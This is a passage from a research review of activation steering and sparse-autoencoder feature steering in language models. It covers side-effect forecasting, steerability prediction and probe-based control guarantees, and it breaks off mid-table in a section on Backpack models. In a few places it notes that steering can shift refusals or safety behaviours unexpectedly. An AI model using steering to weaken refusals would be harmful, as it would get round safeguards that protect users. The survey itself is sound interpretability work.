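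*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* and the other personality studies don't settle whether this would be enough for every trait. But in one of them, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode steering vectors that pushed the other way.

As a defender of the opacity argument could point out, a prompt is more readable than a vector. People choose the word "concise" because they know what it means, while they choose a vector because it did well in tests. This may be why prompts so often have roughly the intended effect. But knowing what "concise" means doesn't let anyone predict how much less expert an answer will seem. Small changes of wording can also matter a lot, even when both versions are readable. In English tests on Gemma-2-9B, Yang and colleagues' fixed sentence lowered relevance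 by 0.51 points, compared with 0.04 for the prompts written for each concept, although the fixed sentence also had a stronger target effect.

These comparisons also measure how large side effects are, not whether anyone could have predicted them, so the success of prompting doesn't refute the claim that readable parts would make control more predictable. It does raise the standard that readable parts must meet in practice, because a user who only wants a polite, concise assistant can already ask for one in a sentence.

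Steering still has some advantages over Prompt Steering. Its strength is adjustable, and it can produce stronger target effects if the user accepts the side effects. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which steering withstood adversarial prompts that defeated control by prompting or fine-tuning. Developers who need these advantages can't simply switch to prompting, so the unpredictable side effects of steering remain a problem for them.

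## Forecasting effects without understanding the parts

The most serious objection to the opacity argument is that developers don't need to understand a steering vector if they can forecast its effects from measurements, as doctors do with lithium. Forecasting would also work on the models people already use, whereas interpretable parts generally require a new kind of model.

### The side effects of steering 67 behaviours

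To find out whether side effects follow a pattern, Ong and colleagues first measured them on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, using analogies or detecting harmful intent. Some vectors didn't reliably change their target behaviour, which left 52 usable vectors on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen.

They applied each usable vector to 96 prompts at five strengths, from pushing against the behaviour to pushing towards it, and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line relating the score to the steering strength, then averaged the slopes over all prompts. For example, if the fitted empathy score rises by an average of 0.3 over the full range of strengths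 for the analogy vector, the side effect of analogies on empathy is 0.3. Measuring all these effects took about 128,000 answers per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative, the habit of offering unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. In a small check, random vectors at 7.5 times the usual strength moved scores by only about 0.007, so generally disturbing the model can't explain these effects.

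A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the table. Steering tends to make answers either more elaborate, with more examples, explanation and initiative, or terser. Changes in length explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, so the pattern isn't simply a matter of length. Overlap in meaning among the 67 behaviours doesn't fully explain it either, because the leading pattern in unsteered answers explained only 9–10% of the variance. But about half of the significant side effects were mostly separate from this pattern, and in the Gemma models it accounted for less than half of the effects on core safety behaviours. A developer who expected only longer or shorter answers would miss these effects.

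### Why similar vectors don't have similar effects

Comparing steering vectors is a common shortcut for predicting side effects, but it misses that these can depend on which behaviour is steered, as with thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty. If the vectors for concision and refusal have a high cosine similarity, for example, the developer expects steering towards concision to increase refusals. Ong and colleagues found that, among pairs where steering either behaviour significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26%. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric score, predicts the same sign for both effects, so it gets one of them wrong in these pairs.

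This flaw alone would be tolerable, because a symmetric score that was otherwise perfect would still get 87–91% of the signs right across these pairs. But cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several variants explained 23%. The best variant also differed between models, and a developer could identify it only by measuring the side effects.

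Some developers check whether a vector is safe by measuring its similarity to the refusal vector. This similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

### A forecast from unsteered text

The forecasting method that Ong and colleagues propose has two components, both learned from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. One is a set of probes. Each probe is a list of weights, r, that estimates from a hidden state how strongly an answer shows a particular behaviour. The other is a matrix, W, that predicts the hidden state four or five layers after the steered layer from the hidden state at the steered layer. The forecast is

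(W·v) · r

where W·v estimates what the added vector v will have become by the later layer, and the dot product with r estimates how much this changes the behaviour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the later hidden state has two entries. The vector for concision shifts it by (0.5, 0.4) and the vector for expertise shifts it by (0, 1). The probe for expertise is (−1, 0.5) and the probe for concision is (0.6, 0.3). Steering towards concision then changes expertise by

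0.5 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.3

while steering towards expertise changes concision by 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The forecast can give opposite signs because the steered behaviour enters through its vector and the other behaviour through its probe. It also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, since they only need a probe.

One fixed matrix can be of use even though, by the second premise of the opacity argument, a vector's effect depends on the context. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) offer an explanation in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They compared the slopes that relate small changes in a layer's input to changes in its output. In models of several sizes and families, these slopes were strongly correlated across the different hidden states that text can produce at a given layer. This weakens the second premise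 for single layers, but small differences can still add up over dozens of layers and a long answer. W only has to cover four or five layers. On ordinary text, it explained 88% and 92% of the variance in later hidden states for the Gemma models, but only 52% for Qwen.

### What a developer could rely on

Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on behaviours whose side effects they had not used to set up the method. They limited the main test to the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could reliably detect.

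Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50–58% of the time. Cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% right on its own top 10%, and the differences between the two methods could be due to chance. Cosine similarity must fail on the opposite-signed pairs, but nobody has shown that the new method predicts signs better overall.

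The new method ranks side effects, from the largest increase to the largest decrease, better than cosine similarity does. The rank correlation between forecast and measurement, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one, was 0.27 to 0.39 for the new method and 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Both are far below the 0.79 to 0.91 or so that a perfect forecast would have scored, given the noise in the measurements. When all 67 behaviours were included, the new method's correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.30.

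The method predicts the sign of large effects much more reliably. When it flagged an effect that turned out to be among the largest tenth, it got the sign right 90–97% of the time. However, it flagged only about a fifth of these effects. To catch around two-thirds of them, a developer would have to flag half of all effects.

Suppose a developer wants to make a support assistant more empathetic and has time to check five side effects. If they checked the five behaviours that the forecast ranks highest, on average between one and two would be among those most affected. Checking the five behaviours that steering disturbs most across all vectors would catch two or three, but the developer can only identify these if someone has already measured the side effects of many other vectors on the same model. The forecast is therefore useful for choosing which behaviours to test and which direction of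 change to expect, but it doesn't replace the tests.

It also doesn't give the size of a change in points. The length of W·v helps rank whole vectors by how much they disturb other behaviours in total, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.79, although part of this correlation comes from differences in steering strength.

The forecasts are also averages over all six sets of prompts. Repeating the measurements on Gemma-3-4B with different prompts gave fairly consistent average side effects for each pair of behaviours, but the way each set differed from that average was not consistent (correlation 0.28). A developer therefore can't use the forecasts to conclude that a vector is harmless in coding questions but makes the model curt with upset customers.

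All of this depends on the judging model recognising the behaviours correctly. A second judge from another model family agreed with it closely (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the rankings agreed well for only four behaviours.

### Predicting whether steering will work

A simpler problem is to forecast whether steering will have its target effect at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens for this. The lens multiplies an earlier layer's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the last layer, which shows the token the model would favour if it stopped there. A concept's score at a layer is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the right answer first, such as "Asia" for "Japan is located in".

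Billa compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and similar prompts. A concept's highest score across layers predicted how much steering could raise the probability of the target answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Continents scored 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed their probabilities by less than 0.01.

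Some of this success comes easily, because concepts that score zero hardly respond to steering. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 on two models and 0.84 to 0.93 on three others. One exception is gender, which scored 0.50, but steering towards "she" raised the word's probability by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which isn't entirely convincing, because the probability could still have more than doubled.

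The score is also useful for choosing a layer. To make Gemma-2-2B write about Paris instead of London, Billa added a vector at layer 22, where the score was 0.20. The model then continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same kind of vector had no effect at the middle layer, the usual choice, where the score was zero. However, the main tests only involve one-token answers. In an earlier comparison of five groups of tasks with less uniform prompts, the score didn't significantly predict which concepts would respond to steering.

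Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, study full answers. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to writing as a caring friend, on 50 prompts. They used two kinds of vector, each at up to 45 strengths, and generated 1.4 million answers in total. A judging model labelled an answer as understeered if it lacked the concept, oversteered if it no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful if it showed the concept and addressed the prompt coherently. Its labels agreed well with human raters' labels on 600 answers.

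Between 11% and 23% of steered answers succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector. These figures average over all steering strengths, including many that were obviously too weak or too strong, so they don't show the chance of success after careful tuning. The strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Steering towards surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, succeeded only 7–15% of the time.

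Fan and colleagues then built SteerBoost, which predicts the label from the start of an answer. It generates the first six tokens with the steered model, then runs the unsteered model over the same text. Because the text is identical, any difference between the two models' hidden states comes from the steering. A set of decision trees, trained on the labelled answers, predicts the label from the size and direction of these differences at several tokens and layers. The first two tokens carried more than three-quarters of the weight in SteerBoost's predictions for difference-of-means vectors.

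The macro-F1 score measures how accurately SteerBoost predicts the three labels. For each label, it combines the share of cases that the predictor finds with the share of its predictions that are right, then averages the three results. A perfect predictor scores 1. For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. It caught 87–93% of oversteered answers but mistook 20–37% of successful ones for understeered.

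SteerBoost is most practical for tuning steering strength. When it chose up to 20 strengths to try for each prompt, Fan and colleagues found a successful one 98% as often as when they tried every strength, while generating only 11% as many tokens.

SteerBoost can only make a forecast after steering has started, so it is more like the blood test that checks a lithium dose than the calculation that sets the first one. This is a minor drawback for developers, who can discard a few tokens before anyone reads them. But the success label only means that the answer was coherent and contained the concept. The answer could still sound less expert than the unsteered one, or help with something the unsteered model would have refused.

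### Guarantees about hidden states

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, offers guarantees instead of forecasts. In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) distinguish steering, which pushes a model towards a result without any guarantee, from control, which keeps some quantity within stated limits. Their method keeps the model's hidden states within such limits.

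For a quality such as toxicity, they train a linear probe at each layer to estimate the quality from the hidden state. The user then sets an allowed range for the probe's estimate. If the estimate is already in the range, the method does nothing. If it is too high, the method adds the shortest vector that brings it down to the limit:

θ = w · (s − w·x) / ‖w‖²

Here x is the hidden state, w the probe's weights, ‖w‖ the length of w, and s the highest allowed value of w·x. Suppose w is (3, 4) and x is (2, −1). Then w·x is 2, which the probe converts to an 88% chance of toxicity. To bring this down to 50%, w·x has to be 0, so the method adds (−0.24, −0.32) to x. The new hidden state is (1.76, −1.32), and its dot product with w is 0.

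The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the probe's estimate. For it to cover the text too, the probe would have to be right for every hidden state the model can reach, which Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge rarely happens. Their toxicity probes were about 90% accurate at the middle layers, and their sentiment probes a little over 80%. Lowering the limit steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative texts, but even the strictest setting didn't eliminate them.

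They also used the method to make models continue English texts in Spanish. A classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was Spanish, with these averages:

| Type of text | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the probes' training data | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| Poems | 99% | 82% | 99% |
| European parliamentary debates | 99% | 61% | 99% |
| Computer code | 89% | 29% | 93% |

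Gemma often switched to French or Portuguese instead of Spanish. The probes had been trained only to tell Spanish from English, so they may have classified other Romance languages as Spanish. If so, the hidden states met the guarantee even though the text was in the wrong language.

Skifstad and colleagues use the approximately constant slopes they found to account for later layers when choosing what to add at each layer. They also prove limits on how far a concept's reading can end up from its target. These limits allow for errors in the linear approximation, but like LiSeCo's, they apply to the hidden state, not the text.

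### Guarantees from sampling

It is also possible to guarantee something about the output without looking inside the model. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask which outputs a user can get from a given starting point. They divide the possible results into a limited number of ranges, such as ten levels of formality, try many randomly chosen instructions, and record which ranges come up. The number of trials they need is

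m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

where N is the number of ranges, p the smallest probability that counts as reachable, and δ the accepted risk of missing a reachable range. (There must also be at least N trials.) The formula follows from simple probability. A range with probability p fails to appear in m trials with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing at least one of N such ranges is at most N(1 − p)^m. With ten ranges, a p of 5% and a risk of 5%, 104 trials are enough.

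The method then repeats this for many starting prompts and keeps only the ranges reached from all of them. With enough starting prompts, this identifies the outputs a user can get from nearly any starting prompt, again with a known risk of error.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at particular levels of formality, and after each attempt gave the model both the requested score and the actual one. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach every level within five attempts. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B couldn't. A model that could reach every level didn't necessarily produce the one requested, and the models often overshot despite the feedback. Qwen3-14B, asked once without examples, missed the requested score by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random scores would have missed by 0.33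 on average.

The guarantee assumes very little about the model, but it depends on the choice of instructions. If no output in a given range appears during sampling, such outputs are probably rare for instructions drawn the same way, but a cleverly worded prompt might still produce one. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantees don't carry over if the distribution of instructions, the way of measuring the output or the starting prompts change. This is a precise version of the opacity argument's third premise, that tests in some contexts don't show what happens in others.

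### New conditions and the meaning of probes

A defender of the opacity argument can reply that these forecasts have held up only for the kinds of behaviour and context in which researchers tested them. Ong and colleagues tested held-out behaviours, but on the same six kinds of prompt. Training the probes and the matrix on up to 55 kinds of prompt hardly changed the results, but this doesn't show how well the method would work on a seventh kind. Gemma's results on code show that a linear probe can fail badly on unfamiliar text, at least in a small model.

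The forecasts also cover only behaviours someone has thought of. Siu and colleagues found political shifts when steering language models against hallucination. A developer who hadn't trained a probe for political opinions would get no warning of those shifts, however accurate the other probes were.

The other reply is that forecasts based on probes do rely on some understanding, because a probe attaches a meaning to a direction in the space of hidden states. Similarly, the logit lens translates a hidden state into words. The success of both methods therefore supports part of the opacity argument, the claim that reading a model's internal quantities helps people predict what changing them will do.

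Most of the error in Ong and colleagues' forecasts came from the probes. When they replaced the estimate W·v with the shift measured during steering, the rank correlations for newly steered behaviours were still only 0.33–0.45. When they refitted the probes to the measured side effects of other vectors, the correlations rose to 0.65–0.70. Better readings of the hidden states therefore do lead to much better forecasts, but this improvement came from more data about what steering does and required no better understanding of the model.

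A probe's label can also be misleading about what information the model uses. Billa trained a probe that identified the answer with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of a model, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Those layers contained the information, but not in a form that let the added vector change the output.

None of these methods is guaranteed to predict the change in a logit within a stated tolerance, which Madsen and colleagues require. A developer deciding which side effects to test may not need that precision. It matters more to someone who wants to know the size of a small correction, such as weakening the link between "CEO" and "he", before making it.

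## Steering with features found inside trained models

Researchers can build interpretable parts into a new model or look for them in a trained one. Looking is more convenient because it works on models already in use and doesn't change their weights. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each of a model's hidden states as a combination of a few features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the features they found responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made the model talk about the bridge.

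### Encoding, decoding and changing one feature

If models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the individual entries of a hidden state won't each have one meaning. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites the hidden state h as a much longer list of feature activations, z:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

Training sets the weights W_enc and the constants b_enc, and σ turns weak activations into zero. One common version of σ removes every activation below a learned threshold, and another keeps only the k largest. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from the features that remain:

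ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each feature has its own column in W_dec, a fixed direction that the decoder multiplies by the feature's activation. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few features active.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries and the autoencoder has three features, for snow, music and tax, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of the hidden state with the same direction the decoder uses, and sets scores below 1 to zero. The hidden state (2.1, 0.4) scores 2.1 for snow, 0.4 for music and 0.94 for tax, so only snow stays active. The decoder rebuilds the state as (2.1, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0.4).

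To steer towards snow, a user could set its activation to 5. The decoder then gives (5, 0), and adding the error back gives (5, 0.4), from which the remaining layers continue. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steer in this way. The result is the same as adding 2.9 times the snow direction to the original state. In general, setting feature f to the value α gives

h′ = h + (α − z_f)·d_f

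where z_f is the feature's original activation and d_f its direction. Feature steering is therefore ordinary activation steering with a vector that comes with a label. Some versions leave out the error, which alters the hidden state even if nobody changes a feature.

A feature's label comes from a separate step. People usually collect texts in which the feature is strongly active and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common.

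### When a feature is active and what it does

A label of this kind describes when a feature is active, but the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the feature's direction. The autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct hidden states, so its training does not ensure that the label matches this effect.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a layer 8 feature from the Gemma-2 models that is active on the word "primary". When they amplified it while the model continued "She saw a", a medium strength produced a sentence about a teacher, and a high strength made the model repeat "school" over and over. The model seems to have continued as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers apparently use this feature to predict what comes after "primary", so amplifying it doesn't produce the word itself.

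A feature at layer 22 showed the opposite pattern. The words that activated it most strongly were unrelated to hair, but amplifying it made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

To see how common this is, Arad and colleagues applied the logit lens to each feature's direction to list 20 tokens the feature should promote. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how likely the listed tokens become when someone amplifies the feature after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

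A feature can also detect something well without being useful for changing it. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that helps distinguish things within the model's knowledge from things outside it. Given one example of each, the feature ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. Steering it had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

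Labels also tend to describe a feature's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's automatic ratings, a typical text that activates the Golden Gate feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Someone who reads only the label would learn what the feature does when it is strongly active, but little about what it contributes to ordinary text.

### Side effects of labelled features

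Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure these effects systematically. The experimenters steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, each at strengths from −20 to 20. They tested the model's general and medical knowledge, its social biases, and its opinions on abortion and immigration.

Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features. Many target effects also went in the expected direction. For example, turning up a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

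The side effects were harder to predict. Raising the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Turning up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. Even the effect on gender bias was unclear from the label. The feature responds to discussions of gender bias, so turning it up could make answers more or less biased, although "awareness" suggests less.

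Two other features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories of the main bias test. Anthropic cautions that the study covered 29 features out of millions and that its estimates were noisy. In a preliminary comparison, prompting was about as effective and as specific as steering with the features.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a commercial tool, Auto Steer, from the company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds the features that distinguish them and chooses new values for those features. Sprejer and colleagues steered two Llama models towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, while the models reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. A judging model rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5:

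| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no control | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 70B, no control | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between behaviours. On the smaller model, steering towards concision left accuracy at 61%, but steering towards being educational cut it to 25%, roughly the result of random guessing on four-option questions. A user would hardly have expected from the descriptions that the second would do more harm. Prompting for the same behaviours didn't lower average accuracy, so the damage probably came from changing the hidden states and not from the behaviours themselves.

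Feature steering may not always do this much harm. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, and the Anthropic study suggests that gentler steering can be much less harmful. Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required marker, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to broken formatting.

Amplifying features that look relevant to a task can make a model worse at it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small experiment that amplified each of the three top-ranked "reasoning" features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on AIME mathematics problems stayed at 27% with one feature and fell to 20% and 10% with the other two. On difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 38% to between 14% and 33%.

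### Readable features and simpler methods

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared four methods for translating hidden states into readable features: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, the tuned lens (a trained version of the logit lens), and linear probes. With each method, they changed one feature, translated the result back into a hidden state, and let the model continue.

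The evaluation used ten topics that are easy to check, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to any of them. An intervention counted as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. A judging model rated coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

On four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the two lenses generally succeeded more often than autoencoder features for a change of the same size. They got the models to mention the topic in roughly 50–60% of texts while keeping coherence near normal. The autoencoder features needed larger changes, which Bhalla and colleagues blame on inaccurate labels. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee responded to beans, including coffee beans, and only sometimes made the model mention coffee. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination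 of success and coherence than any of these methods.

The lenses have an advantage in this test because each of their features is a token, and success means producing a particular word or phrase. It is hard to use them for broader aims. For instance, Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the logit lens to make a model write in French.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used a much larger set of 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to match it. They scored steering from 0 to 2 by the same harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency as Yang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

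| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Prompting benefits from instruction training, so the difference of means is a better comparison for the opacity argument. Like feature steering, this method adds a fixed vector, but the vector has no readable meaning. It did somewhat better than steering with the labelled features.

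The last two rows show that when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved from 0.70 to 0.92 but steering got slightly worse. Correcting a label to describe more accurately when a feature is active evidently isn't enough to make the feature good for steering.

### Choosing features by what they change

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the autoencoders' low scores. Arad and colleagues thought the choice of features caused the low scores, and repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B using only features with high output scores. The average steering score rose from 0.19 in the original benchmark to 0.55 at layer 20, and from 0.14 to 0.47 at layer 31. At layer 31, the new score was higher than that of every other method that changes hidden states with a fixed or trained vector.

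Part of this improvement did not come from selection. When Arad and colleagues repeated the test without removing any features, they already got 0.29 and 0.39, perhaps because they sampled different instructions. Selection therefore improved the score by 86% at layer 20 but by only 21% at layer 31. The new averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the scores for competing methods cover all concepts. The filter may have removed the feature for the concept a user wants.

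Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag but rarely on others. They kept the 50 best matches per forum, excluding features with little effect on the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. For several forums, the average score roughly matched LoRA's in the original benchmark but was below prompting's.

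Leaving out the check on output effects made little difference to the results. This seems to conflict with the finding that input and output features are usually different, but the kind of concept may explain the discrepancy. A text about baseball usually stays on that topic, so a feature that detects baseball is also likely to promote it. A feature that detects the word "primary" is less likely to promote that word, because a different word usually follows it.

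Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products. Choosing features that affect the model's output also doesn't guarantee that they will steer it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discarded features that barely changed next-token probabilities, then looked for the strength at which each remaining feature would steer the model. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 failed to steer the model at any strength tested.

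### Features as a developer's tools

A developer can often use a feature without predicting all its effects. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, is a collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters. Each autoencoder has about 32,000 to 128,000 features, depending on the model, of which only 50 or 100 are active at once.

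In one of the team's examples, a model answered an English prompt but unexpectedly mixed in Chinese. The team ranked the features by how active they were in the faulty answer and found one associated with Chinese text, number 6159. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and kept the intended answer in English. In another example, turning up a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style.

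The developers started from a single bad answer and got a plausible diagnosis and a way to test it, without first writing the two sets of examples that a difference-of-means vector requires. That is a practical advantage, but these individual cases don't show how often such repairs work or what else they change.

*Qwen-Scope* also uses features during training. To reduce unwanted language switching, it penalizes the model when features for the wrong language are active. To stop endless repetition, it turns up repetition features so that the model produces bad examples, then uses reinforcement learning to discourage such outputs. Side effects of steering matter less in the second case because nobody uses the steered model to answer questions. *Qwen-Scope* is therefore good evidence that features are useful for developing models, but it doesn't settle whether people can predict what a permanent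 intervention will do.

### Whether the features belong to the model

An autoencoder could produce readable labels and successful edits without finding the features that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial hidden state from about 20 of them, with some features much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in these states, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

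In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real language models but restricted what the autoencoders could learn. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Another language model labelled the features and used the labels to predict which texts would activate them. Its predictions were right 88% of the time for the restricted autoencoder and 90% for a normal one.

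The two also did about equally well at editing facts. A successful edit would, for example, make a model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. So neither readable labels nor successful edits are strong evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

The restricted autoencoder was less random than this may sound, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that training favours. Unrelated directions in so large a space would typically have a cosine close to zero. Learning the directions does help. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed them completely, editing scores fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 after normal training. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

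The features also depend on the training run. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) argues that steering fails unpredictably because several incompatible sets of features can fit the hidden states equally well, so the data don't determine which direction to steer along.

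This matters less for controlling a model than for explaining it, as with the steering vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath found to have much the same effects. A developer who finds no feature for deception, for instance, can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because another run might have found such a feature.

### From a label to a prediction

The fourth premise of the opacity argument requires a part whose contribution to the output people can predict. A sparse autoencoder makes a feature's contribution predictable for the hidden state at one layer, where setting the feature to α adds exactly (α − z_f)·d_f. If later layers passed this addition along unchanged, people could multiply it by the unembedding matrix to get the change in every logit, apart from the effect of the final rescaling.

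Adding a feature's vector to the hidden state changes the computations in later layers, and how it changes them depends on the prefix, as with any steering vector. Adding a snow feature might therefore raise the logit of "snow" by 3 after one prefix and by 0.5 after another, even though the feature's label and the change to the hidden state are the same.

The output score deals with this by running the altered model and measuring the effect. This is a sensible way to choose features, but it isn't a prediction in Madsen and colleagues' sense, and developers are again choosing an intervention by its test results.

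Labels still help with rough forecasts. Someone could have correctly guessed from the anti-abortion feature's label how it would affect answers about abortion, though the label was much less help in predicting its effect on answers about immigration. A difference-of-means vector without a name offers no such hint.

People can calculate a feature's contribution almost exactly if they change the feature after the last layer, where only the rescaling and the unembedding remain. But a change there can affect only the next-token scores, so it amounts to guided decoding. An earlier change can influence how the model processes the rest of the text, but only because later layers transform that change.

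## Backpack models: word vectors whose contribution can be read in advance

Unlike sparse autoencoder features, the readable parts of a Backpack are not followed by layers that could transform what they add. Hewitt and colleagues designed the model for edits like the correction to "CEO".

### From sense vectors to logits

A Backpack has several lists of numbers, called sense vectors, for each token in its vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues mostly used 16 per token, or about 800,000 in total. A small network computes them from the token alone, so they are the same in every text and can be stored in a table after training.

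To predict the next token, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens in the prefix, each multiplied by a weight:

o = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗⱼ · C(xⱼ)ₗ

C(xⱼ)ₗ is the ℓ-th sense vector of the token at position j, and αₗⱼ is its weight. Multiplying o by the unembedding matrix E gives the logits.

The weights come from an ordinary transformer, which reads the whole prefix. They are never negative, and for each sense number, they add up to 1 across the prefix. The transformer is as opaque as any other, but it only sets the weight on each sense vector.

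Since everything after the weights is multiplication and addition, each sense vector makes a separate contribution to the logits:

αₗⱼ · (E·C(xⱼ)ₗ)

The part in brackets is fixed, so anyone can calculate it before seeing any text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each word has only two sense vectors and the prefix is "Nurse says":

| Sense vector | Adds to "she" | Adds to "he" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
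| "Nurse", sense 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
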